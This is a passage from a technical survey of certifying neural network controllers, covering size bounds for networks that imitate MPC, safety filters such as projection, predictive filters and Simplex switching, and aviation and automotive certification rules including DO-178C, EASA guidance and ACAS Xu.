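Li and You evaluated these formulas for a double integrator with a horizon of ten and 115 critical regions. The tolerated error is 0.0078, D is 10.95 and S is 1.41, so the right-hand side is about 2.2 × 10¹². With d = 200, the smallest suitable w is 2,740. The resulting network is 666,000 neurons wide and 2,223 layers deep, and has about 10¹⁵ parameters.

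The small network described earlier, trained and verified for the same system, has three hidden layers of eight neurons and only 177 parameters. Its proven error of 0.0009 is well within the tolerance and it never exceeds the input limits, so it has the same guarantees that the theorem provides for the much larger network.

Much of this gap comes from the proof's construction. By a rough calculation, a lookup grid with about 8 million entries would also approximate any function with this slope to within 0.0078, and it would be 100 million times smaller than the prescribed network. The rest of the gap arises because the theorem has to cover every function with this slope, including functions that go up and down thousands of times across the state space. The MPC law, by contrast, is constant on most of the set and has only 115 affine pieces.

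A worst-case bound like this proves that a large enough network exists, but not that a smaller one would fail, so it can't help an engineer choose between 100 and 10,000 parameters. The engineer has to guess a size, train the network and verify it.

The bound may still be useful for comparing designs. It depends only on the ratio S/δ, so a gentler MPC law helps as much as a larger tolerance. At a fixed width, halving the error multiplies the number of layers in the bound by 2^(n/2), which is 2 for two states and 64 for twelve. The networks an engineer actually needs may grow more slowly than the bound.

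### A smaller neighbourhood of the target

Fabiani and Goulart's stability argument uses the steepest slope of the MPC cost V anywhere in the set, which gives a final neighbourhood in which V is at most a constant times the error δ. Because V grows with the square of the distance from the target, the neighbourhood's radius is proportional to √δ, so an error 100 times smaller makes the radius only ten times smaller.

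That can't be the true behaviour near the target, because the closed loop under the MPC law is linear there, so halving an error halves its effect.

Li and You use the fact that V, like the bottom of a bowl, becomes flatter towards the target. They prove that for some constant c and any two states x and y with a feasible plan,

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ c × max(‖x‖, ‖y‖) × ‖x − y‖

The same error therefore raises V by less near the target. The rise is at most a‖x‖δ + bδ², for constants a and b, and V ends up below a constant times δ², so the radius of the final neighbourhood is proportional to δ.

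For the scalar system, V = 2x² near the target, and the next state is 0.4x plus the error. On the middle region V has a slope of at most 5, so the old argument gives V(x⁺) ≤ 0.16V(x) + 5δ. The new one gives

V(x⁺) ≤ 0.16V(x) + 1.6|x|δ + 2δ²

| Largest error δ | Radius from the old argument | Radius from the new argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.083 |
| 0.0005 | 0.039 | 0.00083 |

The new radius is exact here, because it matches the resting point found earlier for a constant error of 0.05.

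For the verified network with 177 parameters, the old argument guarantees that V falls to 4.37, and the new one guarantees that it falls to 0.63. The new neighbourhood covers 1% of the area of the starting set, but its farthest point is still 0.77 from the target. That is about 850 times the network's error, so the constants are far from sharp. All 60 simulated trajectories entered the neighbourhood within nine steps and then continued to the target, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

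### Twelve states

Li and You also studied a chain of six masses with twelve states, three inputs and a horizon of 20, for which the explicit table is impractical to compute. For this system, the right-hand side of the size condition is about 10⁶⁷ for the largest tolerated error. It rises to 10⁸⁰ if the system must come within 0.1 of the target, and to 10¹⁰⁴ if it must come within 0.001.

To reduce these figures, they let the permitted error vary with the state. It is small near the target, grows in proportion to the distance and then levels off. A network can achieve this if the controller stretches the state space around the target before passing the state to the network, and scales down the network's output in that region. The right-hand side then becomes 10⁷³ for 0.1 and 10⁷⁷ for 0.001. The scaled controller uses distances and logarithms, so it is no longer piecewise-affine, and the region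 lists and mixed-integer programs from earlier sections don't directly apply.

They trained four networks, one with and one without scaling for each of the two target sizes. Each network has 77,187 parameters and three hidden layers of 192 neurons. They measured the errors on 300,000 random states.

| Target radius | Network | Test states within the permitted error | Largest error | Final distance from target |
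|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | unscaled | 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | scaled | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.000008 |
| 0.001 | unscaled | 0.02% | 0.008 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | scaled | 99.4% | 0.18 | 0.0000004 |

Scaling works near the target, but the theorem requires the error to be within its bound at every state, and all four networks exceeded the bound at some test states. The scaled networks' largest errors were 0.09 and 0.18, well above 0.051, the largest error the theorem allows at any state. Li and You also estimated several of the theorem's constants from samples. In simulations from 40 random starting states, all four networks kept the system inside the chosen set and brought it to rest, but there is no proof that any of them always will.

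### Training networks that are easier to check

Two networks with the same architecture take equally long to evaluate, but one can take far longer to verify. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects how long it takes to optimise over a network in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. They used the mixed-integer encoding from the section on imitation, with one switch per neuron. Their networks approximate mathematical functions and chemical processes, not control laws, but searching for a network's highest output is much like searching for its largest error.

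Their method removes regions from a network that someone has already trained:

1. Evaluate the network at many sample inputs and find neurons that are active in at most 10% of them. Lower each neuron's constant until it is inactive at every sample, then remove it.
2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are almost proportional to each other.
3. Find neurons that are active in at least 90% of the samples, and raise their constants until they are always active. They no longer need a switch.

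After each change, the method adjusts the next layer's constants to compensate for the average error, limiting how far each constant can move. On a small random network, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44.

The main test with region counts used networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Plate and colleagues trained five of them normally and five with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The times below are how long the solver took on average to find the lowest output, first with its default settings and then with tighter bounds on each neuron.

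| Network | Regions | Default time (s) | Time with tighter bounds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 6,717 | 147 | 49 |
| No weight penalty, region-reduced | 5,670 | 49 | 20 |
| Weight penalty | 8,560 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Weight penalty, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 | 1.6 |

Region reduction removed 16% to 18% of the regions and often cut optimisation time by a much larger percentage. But the networks trained with the penalty were 14 times faster to optimise over than the others, even though they had more regions, so the number of regions alone doesn't determine optimisation time. Smaller weights also lead to tighter bounds on the neurons, which let the solver discard many branches early.

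The difference was even larger for networks with eight hidden layers of 30 neurons that model biomass gasification. Within two hours, the solver finished none of the five networks trained without the penalty, but it solved all five trained with it in an average of 19 seconds. Region reduction let it solve the unpenalised networks in about two and a half minutes. An engineer who still controls the training should probably try the weight penalty first, since it takes almost no extra effort.

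In a larger planning problem for aviation fuel with three networks, region reduction cut the solving time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. But it left two instances without a solution, probably because small errors in one network's outputs violated a constraint.

A controller's rarely active neurons can be the ones that matter most. In the two-neuron network for the scalar system, if the sample states lie symmetrically between −3 and 3, with fewer than a tenth above 1.25 and fewer than a tenth below −1.25, the method makes one neuron permanently inactive and the other permanently active. The network then reduces to u = −0.8x, with one region instead of three, and outputs −2.4 at x = 3, although the limit is −1. Clipping the output would fix this, but in a larger network a rarely active neuron may do something that clipping can't replace. Plate and colleagues check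 accuracy only on samples, so a reduced controller needs its own proof.

### States, neurons and control inputs

The network takes the system's states as inputs and outputs the control inputs. Adding a state, a neuron or a control input affects the controller's complexity very differently. Plate and colleagues quote an upper bound on the number of regions, which applies the one-layer formula from the section on enumeration to each hidden layer and multiplies the results. For five hidden layers, the bound gives the following values.

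| States | Neurons per layer | Control inputs | Upper bound on regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.9 × 10³¹ |

Trained networks have far fewer regions than this bound allows, but the bound shows what could make the number grow. Extra states raise the bound most, though they add only a few multiplications to each evaluation. They are also the reason for the exponent n in Li and You's size condition.

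Adding neurons to a network gives it more regions, and each extra neuron adds a binary variable to the mixed-integer program, but the MPC table doesn't change. Evaluation time grows with the square of the network's width but only in proportion to its number of layers.

An extra control input adds only a few weights to the network's last layer and leaves the activation regions unchanged. But it makes the network harder to compare with an MPC law, because it adds N planned inputs to the MPC problem, along with their limits and switches. This probably explains why a second control input slowed Fabiani and Goulart's error program so much, although the network had only one more neuron. A check that uses a separate Lyapunov function avoids this difficulty because it doesn't contain the MPC problem.

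## What can be certified when the network is too large to analyse?

TaxiNet, the network with the most neurons in Yarbrough and colleagues' enumeration benchmark, has 1,064 neurons and about 200,000 parameters (weights and constants). Many robot policies are now far larger. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most still build on fairly small image-and-language networks, with 2 billion parameters for instance, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one with 552 billion in *ScaleVLA*, almost three million times as many as TaxiNet. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA scaled a multi-camera driving policy from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested it on city streets.

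Tools that check a single property can handle larger networks than tools that list every region, but network size is only part of the difficulty. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, compared with eight inputs for the largest controllers in the benchmark. A stability proof would also need a model of the camera images produced by every state of the world. ScaleVLA's actions also depend on random numbers, because the network starts from noise and refines it into a movement in four steps. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models can now issue robot actions directly, though with uneven reliability. An engineer who uses such a model through an online service may not have access to its weights.

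The alternative is to leave the network unverified and put a small *safety filter* between it and the machine. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that could lead to a violation. Its proof has to hold for every action the network could propose, so the proof does not depend on the network's size or training. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this separates the design of the filter, which handles safety, from the design of the main controller, which handles performance.

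### Projecting the action onto a safe set

The simplest filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the only limits are on the individual inputs, this is the clipping described in earlier sections. With limits on the state, the filter must also account for the states the action leads to.

Karg and Lucia use a *control invariant set* for this, a set of permitted states from each of which some permitted action leads back into the set. At state x, their filter solves

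minimise ‖u − u_NN‖²

subject to u within the input limits and Ax + Bu in the set

The next state is then in the set whatever the network outputs, so a safe action will exist there too. This quadratic program is often much smaller than the MPC problem because it contains only the current input rather than N planned inputs.

The permitted states usually don't form such a set. For example, the cart at p = 3 and v = 2 respects every limit but can't avoid leaving the track. For the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the interval from −4 to 4 is such a set, because at x = 4 the action −0.8 keeps the state at 4. If a faulty controller outputs +1 at x = 3.5, the filter changes the action to −0.2, and the next state is 4 instead of 5.2.

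An explicit MPC table can supply a control invariant set. Karg and Lucia point out that the convex hull of all the corners of the table's critical regions is such a set. This relies on recursive feasibility, so the MPC design should include a terminal set or some other guarantee of it.

Projection also preserves part of the stability argument for imitation networks. Let s be the MPC action, w the network's action and y the projection of w onto a convex set that contains s. The direction from y to w makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from y to s. Otherwise a small move from y towards s would stay in the set and come closer to w, and y would not be the nearest point. So (w − y)·(y − s) is at least zero, and

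‖w − s‖² = ‖w − y‖² + ‖y − s‖² + 2(w − y)·(y − s) ≥ ‖y − s‖²

The projected action is therefore at least as close to the MPC action as the original was. Fabiani and Goulart conclude from this that a network that meets their error condition still meets it after projection.

The inequality holds for the Euclidean norm, but their programs measure the error by its largest component or by the sum of the components' absolute values. With separate limits on each input, this makes no difference, because clipping never moves any component away from the MPC action. For other convex sets, projection can increase the error under either measure. Suppose the safe actions form the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the MPC action is (0, 0) and the network proposes (1, 1). The projection is (1.2, 0.6), so the largest component of the error grows from 1 to 1.2, although the Euclidean error falls from 1.41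 to 1.34. With m control inputs, either measure can grow by a factor of at most √m, so multiplying the error bound by √m repairs the argument.

When the safe actions depend on the state, the MPC action must also be one of them. This condition holds if the filter uses the set that the MPC table covers.

### Keeping a backup plan

A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small safe set in advance and searches for a way back to it while the system runs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the procedure:

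1. The network proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for plans of N inputs that respect all limits and end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first input is closest to the proposal.
3. The filter applies that first input. If some safe plan begins with the network's action, this is the network's action itself.
4. If the filter finds no plan at a later step, it searches again with a shorter horizon. The rest of the last plan always qualifies, and when it runs out, the terminal controller takes over.

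The filter solves an MPC problem with a different cost. For the scalar system, take the terminal set from −1.25 to 1.25 and a horizon of five. At x = 3, suppose the network proposes +0.5, which leads to 4.1. The four remaining steps can reach the terminal set only from states between −3.19 and 3.19, so the filter applies −0.41 instead, which leads to 3.19. With a horizon of 20, it would accept +0.5.

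A longer horizon means fewer interventions but more computation. *Shield-Loco* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a filter that corrects the foot placements of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Planning eight steps ahead instead of six made the corrections gentler but increased the planning time from about 200 to about 400 milliseconds per cycle. While the filter planned, the walking policy ran at 50 hertz and kept the robot upright. All the hardware runs succeeded.

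For a linear system with flat-sided sets, the filter's problem is again a parametric quadratic program. Its parameters are the state and the proposed action, so the methods for building MPC tables can solve it in advance. However, the table now has n + m dimensions instead of n, and explicit MPC can handle only a small number. An approximation may be enough. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) reports one that cut computing time by up to a factor of 100 with similar tracking errors.

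*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) removes the online optimisation altogether. The network outputs a whole plan, and the filter simulates it. The filter accepts the plan if it respects all limits, ends in the terminal set and has an objective value no higher than that of a stored backup plan plus a small tolerance. Otherwise it uses the backup. It then shifts the chosen plan by one step, as in the MPC stability proof, to get the next backup.

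The tolerance is at most a fraction η of the previous stage cost ℓ. If V is the cost of the chosen plan, then

V(next) ≤ V(now) − (1 − η)ℓ

With η = 0.9, V still falls by at least a tenth of the stage cost at every step, so the system converges to the target no matter how bad the network is.

They tested three networks on each of four simulated systems, with 3,000 runs per network.

| System | States | Control inputs | Plans the filter rejected | Time per decision (ms) | Time to solve the MPC problem (ms) |
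|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle among obstacles | 4 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.46 | 12.2 |
| Chain of masses | 9 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.32 | 29.0 |
| Quadcopter | 10 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.36 | 21.6 |
| Robot arm in a shelf | 14 | 7 | 2.8% | 0.38 | 35.3 |

No filtered run broke a limit. Without the filter, the networks broke one in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs.

The low rejection rates depend on the tolerance. With η = 0 and no other allowance, the filter accepted only 4.4% of plans on the robot arm, because both costs are close to zero near the target and tiny differences determine whether a plan passes.

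The network also contributed less than these figures suggest. Every run started from an optimal MPC plan, and following that plan and then the terminal law gave a cost at most 1.6% higher than MPC. On the arm, this gave a slightly lower cost than using the network. The network was much more useful when Clement and colleagues started from a deliberately poor plan, where it reduced the excess cost on the arm from 71% to 5%.

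Their networks are small, but the theorem would also apply to a large network that outputs plans. Vision-language-action models already output short sequences of actions. ScaleVLA produces 16 or 30 actions at a time, in about 216 milliseconds on four data-centre GPUs. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that uses the distance to obstacles to correct such a sequence as a whole. It also describes a test in which the filter steered a real robot arm around a bottle.

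### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a monitor that selects which one acts. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a basic switching rule in which the monitor predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor allows the action; otherwise the backup controller acts. Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that takes over to avoid flying into the ground, is a switching design of this kind.

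The backup controller's invariant set can serve as the safe set. For the scalar system with a state limit of 4, the three-row MPC table is a suitable backup because it keeps any state that starts between −4 and 4 within that interval. If the network outputs +1 at x = 3.5, the next state would be 5.2, so the monitor switches to the table, which outputs −1. This brings the next state to 3.2, whereas projection would have let it reach 4. Switching is simpler than projection but changes the network's action more.

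An explicit MPC table generally suits this role well because its worst-case running time is known and the monitor can check whether the state is in its invariant set by evaluating a list of inequalities.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it does so as soon as it can and the network keeps proposing +1, the scalar system oscillates between about 2 and 4 forever. A common remedy is to switch back only once the state is well inside the safe set. Even then, alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

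The design was built for two real machines: a Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm balances upright, and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, an estimate of the safe controller's region of attraction sets the switching boundary. For the rover, equations that cover every dangerous situation would be hard to write, so the designers instead chose limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles. These limits may work well, but they are engineering judgements that no theorem supports.

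The network and the safety functions run on the same chip in two virtual machines, which a small supervising program keeps apart. The network's machine uses Linux and large software libraries, which have unpredictable delays and are easier to attack. The other machine runs the monitor and the safe controller, and connects to the sensors and motors. The monitor can therefore still switch to the safe controller if the network crashes or its output arrives too late, failures that proofs about the network's weights wouldn't cover.

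### Safe but stuck

A system can stay within every limit and still not do its job. If a network always outputs +1 for the scalar system, the projection filter lets the state rise to 4 and then holds it there indefinitely.

A safety filter can stop a system from reaching its target even when the controller is stable on its own. In *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) studied filters around a stable linear controller. The filter is a quadratic program, so the filtered system is piecewise-affine, with one region for each set of active safety constraints. They proved that any resting point the filter adds lies on the boundary of the safe set, and that within a region with active constraints, any instability runs along that boundary. They also give matrix inequalities, similar to those for quadratic Lyapunov functions, that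 can prove convergence to the original target. These inequalities require an explicit formula for the controller, so they can't be used for a network that is too large to analyse.

Robots have the same problem with obstacles. If something blocks the planned path, repeated projection can keep a robot safe but stuck beside the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a preference for actions that follow a route past the obstacle, while keeping the safety constraint strict. The corrections can also take a robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more varied demonstrations to prepare the policy for them. Neither remedy guarantees that the robot completes its task. The cost test of Clement and colleagues guarantees convergence, but it needs a cost function and a target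 state, and there is no obvious way to define either for a task like "tidy the kitchen".

Filters may also intervene often. In one set of tests in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), the filter changed 11% of actions on a pendulum, 46% on a cart with a pole and 81% on a drone. The filter makes the smallest correction that meets its constraints, so the controller may still do roughly what it was trained to do. Computing time was another obstacle. Each step took about 0.04 seconds for the pendulum and 10 seconds or more for the drone.

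### Wrong models and uncertain states

Suppose the scalar system actually grows by 25% per step, but its projection filter assumes 20%. At x = 4 the filter allows an action of −0.8, which takes the state to 4.2 instead of 4. At 4.2, no permitted action satisfies the filter's constraints, and even the strongest can't stop the state from growing. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

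A robust filter is designed for the worst case. If growth can be anywhere from 20% to 25%, the filter requires 1.25x + u to be at most 4 for positive x. At x = 4 it allows only −1, which keeps the state from rising. The drawback is that it intervenes earlier. At x = 3.5, the largest permitted action is −0.375 instead of −0.2. When the model error has no strict bound, the 2018 version of the predictive filter uses a region around the predicted path that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and tightens the limits accordingly.

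Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery mechanism for disturbances outside the planned range. It lets the plan violate the state limits at a penalty, so a solution always exists, and steers the system back to the states where the normal filter works. If the scalar system really grows by 20% and a single push takes it to 4.2, full force brings it to 4.04 and then 3.85. With 25% growth, the system cannot recover from 4.2.

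The filter also needs the system's state. If a sensor's error has a known bound, the filter can choose an action that is safe for every state consistent with the reading. *System-level Safety Guard* (2023) develops this approach. If the model is exact and readings are accurate to within 0.1, the true state could be 3.6 when the reading is 3.5, so the largest safe action is −0.32.

A safety filter can rely on a known bound on measurement error for a joint angle or a wheel speed. A pedestrian's position usually comes from cameras or scanners, often through another large neural network. That estimate may have no reliable error bound, and the filter can't avoid an obstacle that the perception system has missed. The safety argument can therefore still depend on a large network, even when the policy itself doesn't need to be verified.

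### Computing the safe set

Projection and switching need a safe set computed in advance, and that computation is limited by dimension, as explicit MPC is. *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control* (2020) notes that the standard algorithm for the largest control invariant set may never finish, although it did in the paper's experiments. A smaller set with fewer inequalities is easier to compute and store, but it makes the filter intervene more often. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) offers this trade-off by replacing the online optimisation with one linear program solved in advance, which may make corrections more frequent and stronger.

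Predictive filters partly avoid the problem because the terminal set can be small, which is how Clement and colleagues could handle 14 states. But the terminal set must still meet the conditions of the proof. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, they checked those conditions only on dense samples, so the guarantee for these two systems depends on the conditions also holding between the samples.

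Another option is to learn the safe set. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter corrected a human driver's steering and acceleration in a real car. It took about 3 milliseconds per step, slowed the car before turns, and kept it on the road when the driver failed to make a turn. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) covers filters for camera-based robots, where the safe set is defined in a space of 512 or more dimensions that a network has learned from images. One filter in the paper stopped a robot from spilling a bag's contents, but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

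A learned safe set is a neural network, so the filter needs verifying before it can guarantee anything. If that network is small, the exact methods from the previous sections apply. For example, Ren and colleagues' test for barrier certificates could check a learned set for a system with six states, even if the policy behind the filter had billions of parameters. No exact method described so far can handle anywhere near 512 dimensions.

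## Does a mathematical proof satisfy a safety authority?

There seems to be no public record of an explicit MPC table in a certified product, or even in a mass-produced car. Some may exist, since companies rarely publish what runs inside their controllers. Explicit MPC would be a strong precedent for certifying networks if safety authorities were known to have certified such tables.

### Which MPC controllers have reached production?

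Engines and brakes are good candidates for explicit MPC because they need fast decisions from cheap processors, and experimental projects have tried it on both. Stewart and Borrelli, in *A Model Predictive Control Framework for Industrial Turbodiesel Engine Control*, designed an explicit MPC law small enough for a car's engine control unit and reported preliminary results on a 2.2-litre diesel engine. *An Explicit Nonlinear Model Predictive ABS Controller for Electro Hydraulic Braking Systems* describes an anti-lock brake controller that stopped the vehicle in a shorter distance than a conventional controller. Its developers tested it on a rig that connects real brake hardware to a simulated car.

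Online MPC has moved further toward production use than explicit MPC. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (2018) describes a torque controller that General Motors developed with the software company ODYS for engines scheduled for production from 2018. The controller switches between several linear MPC controllers as the engine's operating conditions change, and solves its quadratic programs while the engine runs. The turbocharger manufacturer Garrett (2021) also offers quadratic programming solvers for engine control units, and its slides appear to mark them as in mass production. So at least one carmaker chose to use the online solver that explicit MPC was meant to remove, presumably because processors had become fast enough.

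The closest thing to a certified explicit controller is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of collisions between aircraft and don't use MPC. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how encounters develop to compute a score for every possible advisory in advance, and stored the scores in large tables. On board, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a change to EU law that permits airliners to carry the version called ACAS Xa. The European Commission adopted the implementing regulation in March 2025. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, as certified. The size of a precomputed table therefore doesn't in itself prevent acceptance.

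### What a table offers an assessor

An assessor can read the worst-case running time of an explicit MPC law from its search tree. For the example with 213 regions, the worst case is 116 arithmetic operations. With an online solver, the developer has to establish such a bound separately.

An assessor can also trace each row to its origin. For example, the scalar table prescribes full force at x = 3 because of the lower input limit, which comes from a requirement about the motor.

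Testing every row is also feasible. The values of an affine formula in n variables at n + 1 suitably placed points determine it everywhere, so five tests per region are enough to check the formulas of a controller with four states and one input. For 213 regions, that is 1,065 tests, plus some on either side of each boundary. An ordinary quadratic programming solver, written by a different team, can supply the expected results.

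Applying the same procedure to a network requires an independent source for the correct action in each region. Rejoin, the largest network in the enumeration benchmark, has eight inputs and about 6.4 million regions, so it would need 57 million tests, which an ordinary computer could run within an hour. But Rejoin was trained by reinforcement learning and has no such source. Comparing its outputs with its own formulas would show only that the code evaluates the network correctly. An imitation network is easier to test because the MPC law provides the expected result.

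### What aviation software rules require

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board civil aircraft. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the same text as ED-12C. Developers first determine the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how thoroughly they have to test it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
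|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | every condition in every decision, showing that each can change the outcome on its own |
| B | hazardous | both outcomes of every decision |
| C | major | every statement |
| D | minor | no coverage requirement |

The tests have to come from the requirements, so statements that no test reaches suggest either a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. At the upper levels, developers also have to trace each piece of source code back to a requirement.

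Meeting either rule gives an assessor little evidence about a trained network. Suppose a programmer writes the two-neuron network for the scalar system as a loop over the neurons, with one if-statement that replaces negative sums with zero. At x = 0, the first neuron's sum is 1 and the second's is −1. A single test there takes both branches and reaches full coverage, even at level A, but visits only one of the three regions. If training had left the second neuron's output weight badly wrong, the test would still pass, because that neuron is inactive at x = 0. Rejoin could run on much the same code, which a few tests would also cover fully.

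Code coverage is weak evidence that a table is correct, too. A sequential search at x = 0 rejects the first row and accepts the second, and so runs nearly every line of the lookup code. The table's advantage is in its data, because an engineer can write a requirement and a test for each row but not for each weight in a network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the planned standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as a gap in current certification, because a machine develops the detailed design of a learned model and nobody can trace that design directly to the functions the aircraft needs. EASA (2026) likewise told a conference of aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

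DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, comes closest to a route for mathematical proofs. It allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, under several conditions:

- The method must be sound, so that it never accepts a false property.
- The developers must state and justify every assumption.
- If proofs replace the coverage measurement, the developers must show that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.
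- Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory.

A Lyapunov function could count as evidence for a requirement such as "the system converges to the target from every state in this set". It cannot show that the requirements are complete, and it does not replace hardware tests.

The program that checks the Lyapunov function may also need to be qualified. Under DO-178C, a tool that replaces a required step needs its own qualification unless someone verifies its output. EASA proposes a similar principle for AI-based tools, with the effort depending on the risk. This favours certificates that a small, separate program can check, because engineers could then search for the function with any software and qualify only the checker.

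### Rules for machine learning at the end of 2026

Aviation has no finished certification standard for machine learning. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, which are detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA plans its first final decisions for 2027.

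Alongside the rules, EASA develops technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The March 2024 issue covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, with consultation open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. A learned controller that acts without a person's approval falls mostly under this new material.

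EASA expects much more evidence than a proof about the finished model. Its conference paper lists the selection and quality of the training data, robustness tests, monitoring in service, control of software versions and a realistic role for the human operator. A stability certificate could support the items on verification and robustness, but it is irrelevant to most of the others. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) also reports criticism that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot check others at all.

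The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (ARP6983 in the US, ED-324 in Europe) is also unfinished. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025 the target was June 2026. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments.

Its first issue will cover only models that developers train by supervised learning and then leave unchanged in service, according to the 2025 presentation, which describes the seventh draft. It will also exclude any function whose safety assessment requires a level above C. An imitation network with a modest role could qualify, but these limits rule out controllers trained by reinforcement learning and any network in sole charge of an airliner's control surfaces, where a failure can be catastrophic. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

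The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with reaching performance thresholds and accepting some errors. This standard is closer to the sampling guarantee of Hertneck and colleagues than to a proof that covers every state. A developer with a complete proof would have stronger evidence than this approach seems to require, but might still have to supply all the data and process documents.

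The first approvals will probably be for functions less demanding than control. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection, as likely candidates. Both inform the crew but do not fly the aircraft. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of research, still describes uncertainty about how to confidently certify applications such as flight control and collision avoidance.

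ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024, covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning in general rather than particular methods such as deep networks, so it gives no specific procedure for a ReLU controller. It is also a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records that work on a companion report began in June.

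### ACAS Xu: a table, then a network

ACAS Xu has provided the longest test of whether a network can replace a trusted table. The early version that researchers study gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its tables take up several gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training networks to replace a score table too large for existing avionics. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the table.

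Most researchers use a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons (*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network*, 2022). That makes 13,305 weights and constants per network and about 600,000 in all, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

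In 2017, a verification tool called Reluplex checked ten properties of these networks. The third property, which is typical, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching. Vincent and Schwager credit methods like Reluplex with starting the field of neural network verification.

This property concerns only one advisory at one moment. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, and so would one that alternated between strong left and strong right every second, although the aircraft would then fly almost straight towards the other aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most research on these networks concerned properties of this kind, while the purpose of the system is to avoid collisions.

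Bak and Tran examined the closed loop of network and aircraft. They divided the possible positions, speeds and headings into small cells and gave the network only rounded values. They then worked backwards from collisions, one decision at a time. At each step, they kept only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. If every such path ends before it reaches a possible starting state, the rounded system is safe. Some paths did reach one, so Bak and Tran made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also happen without rounding.

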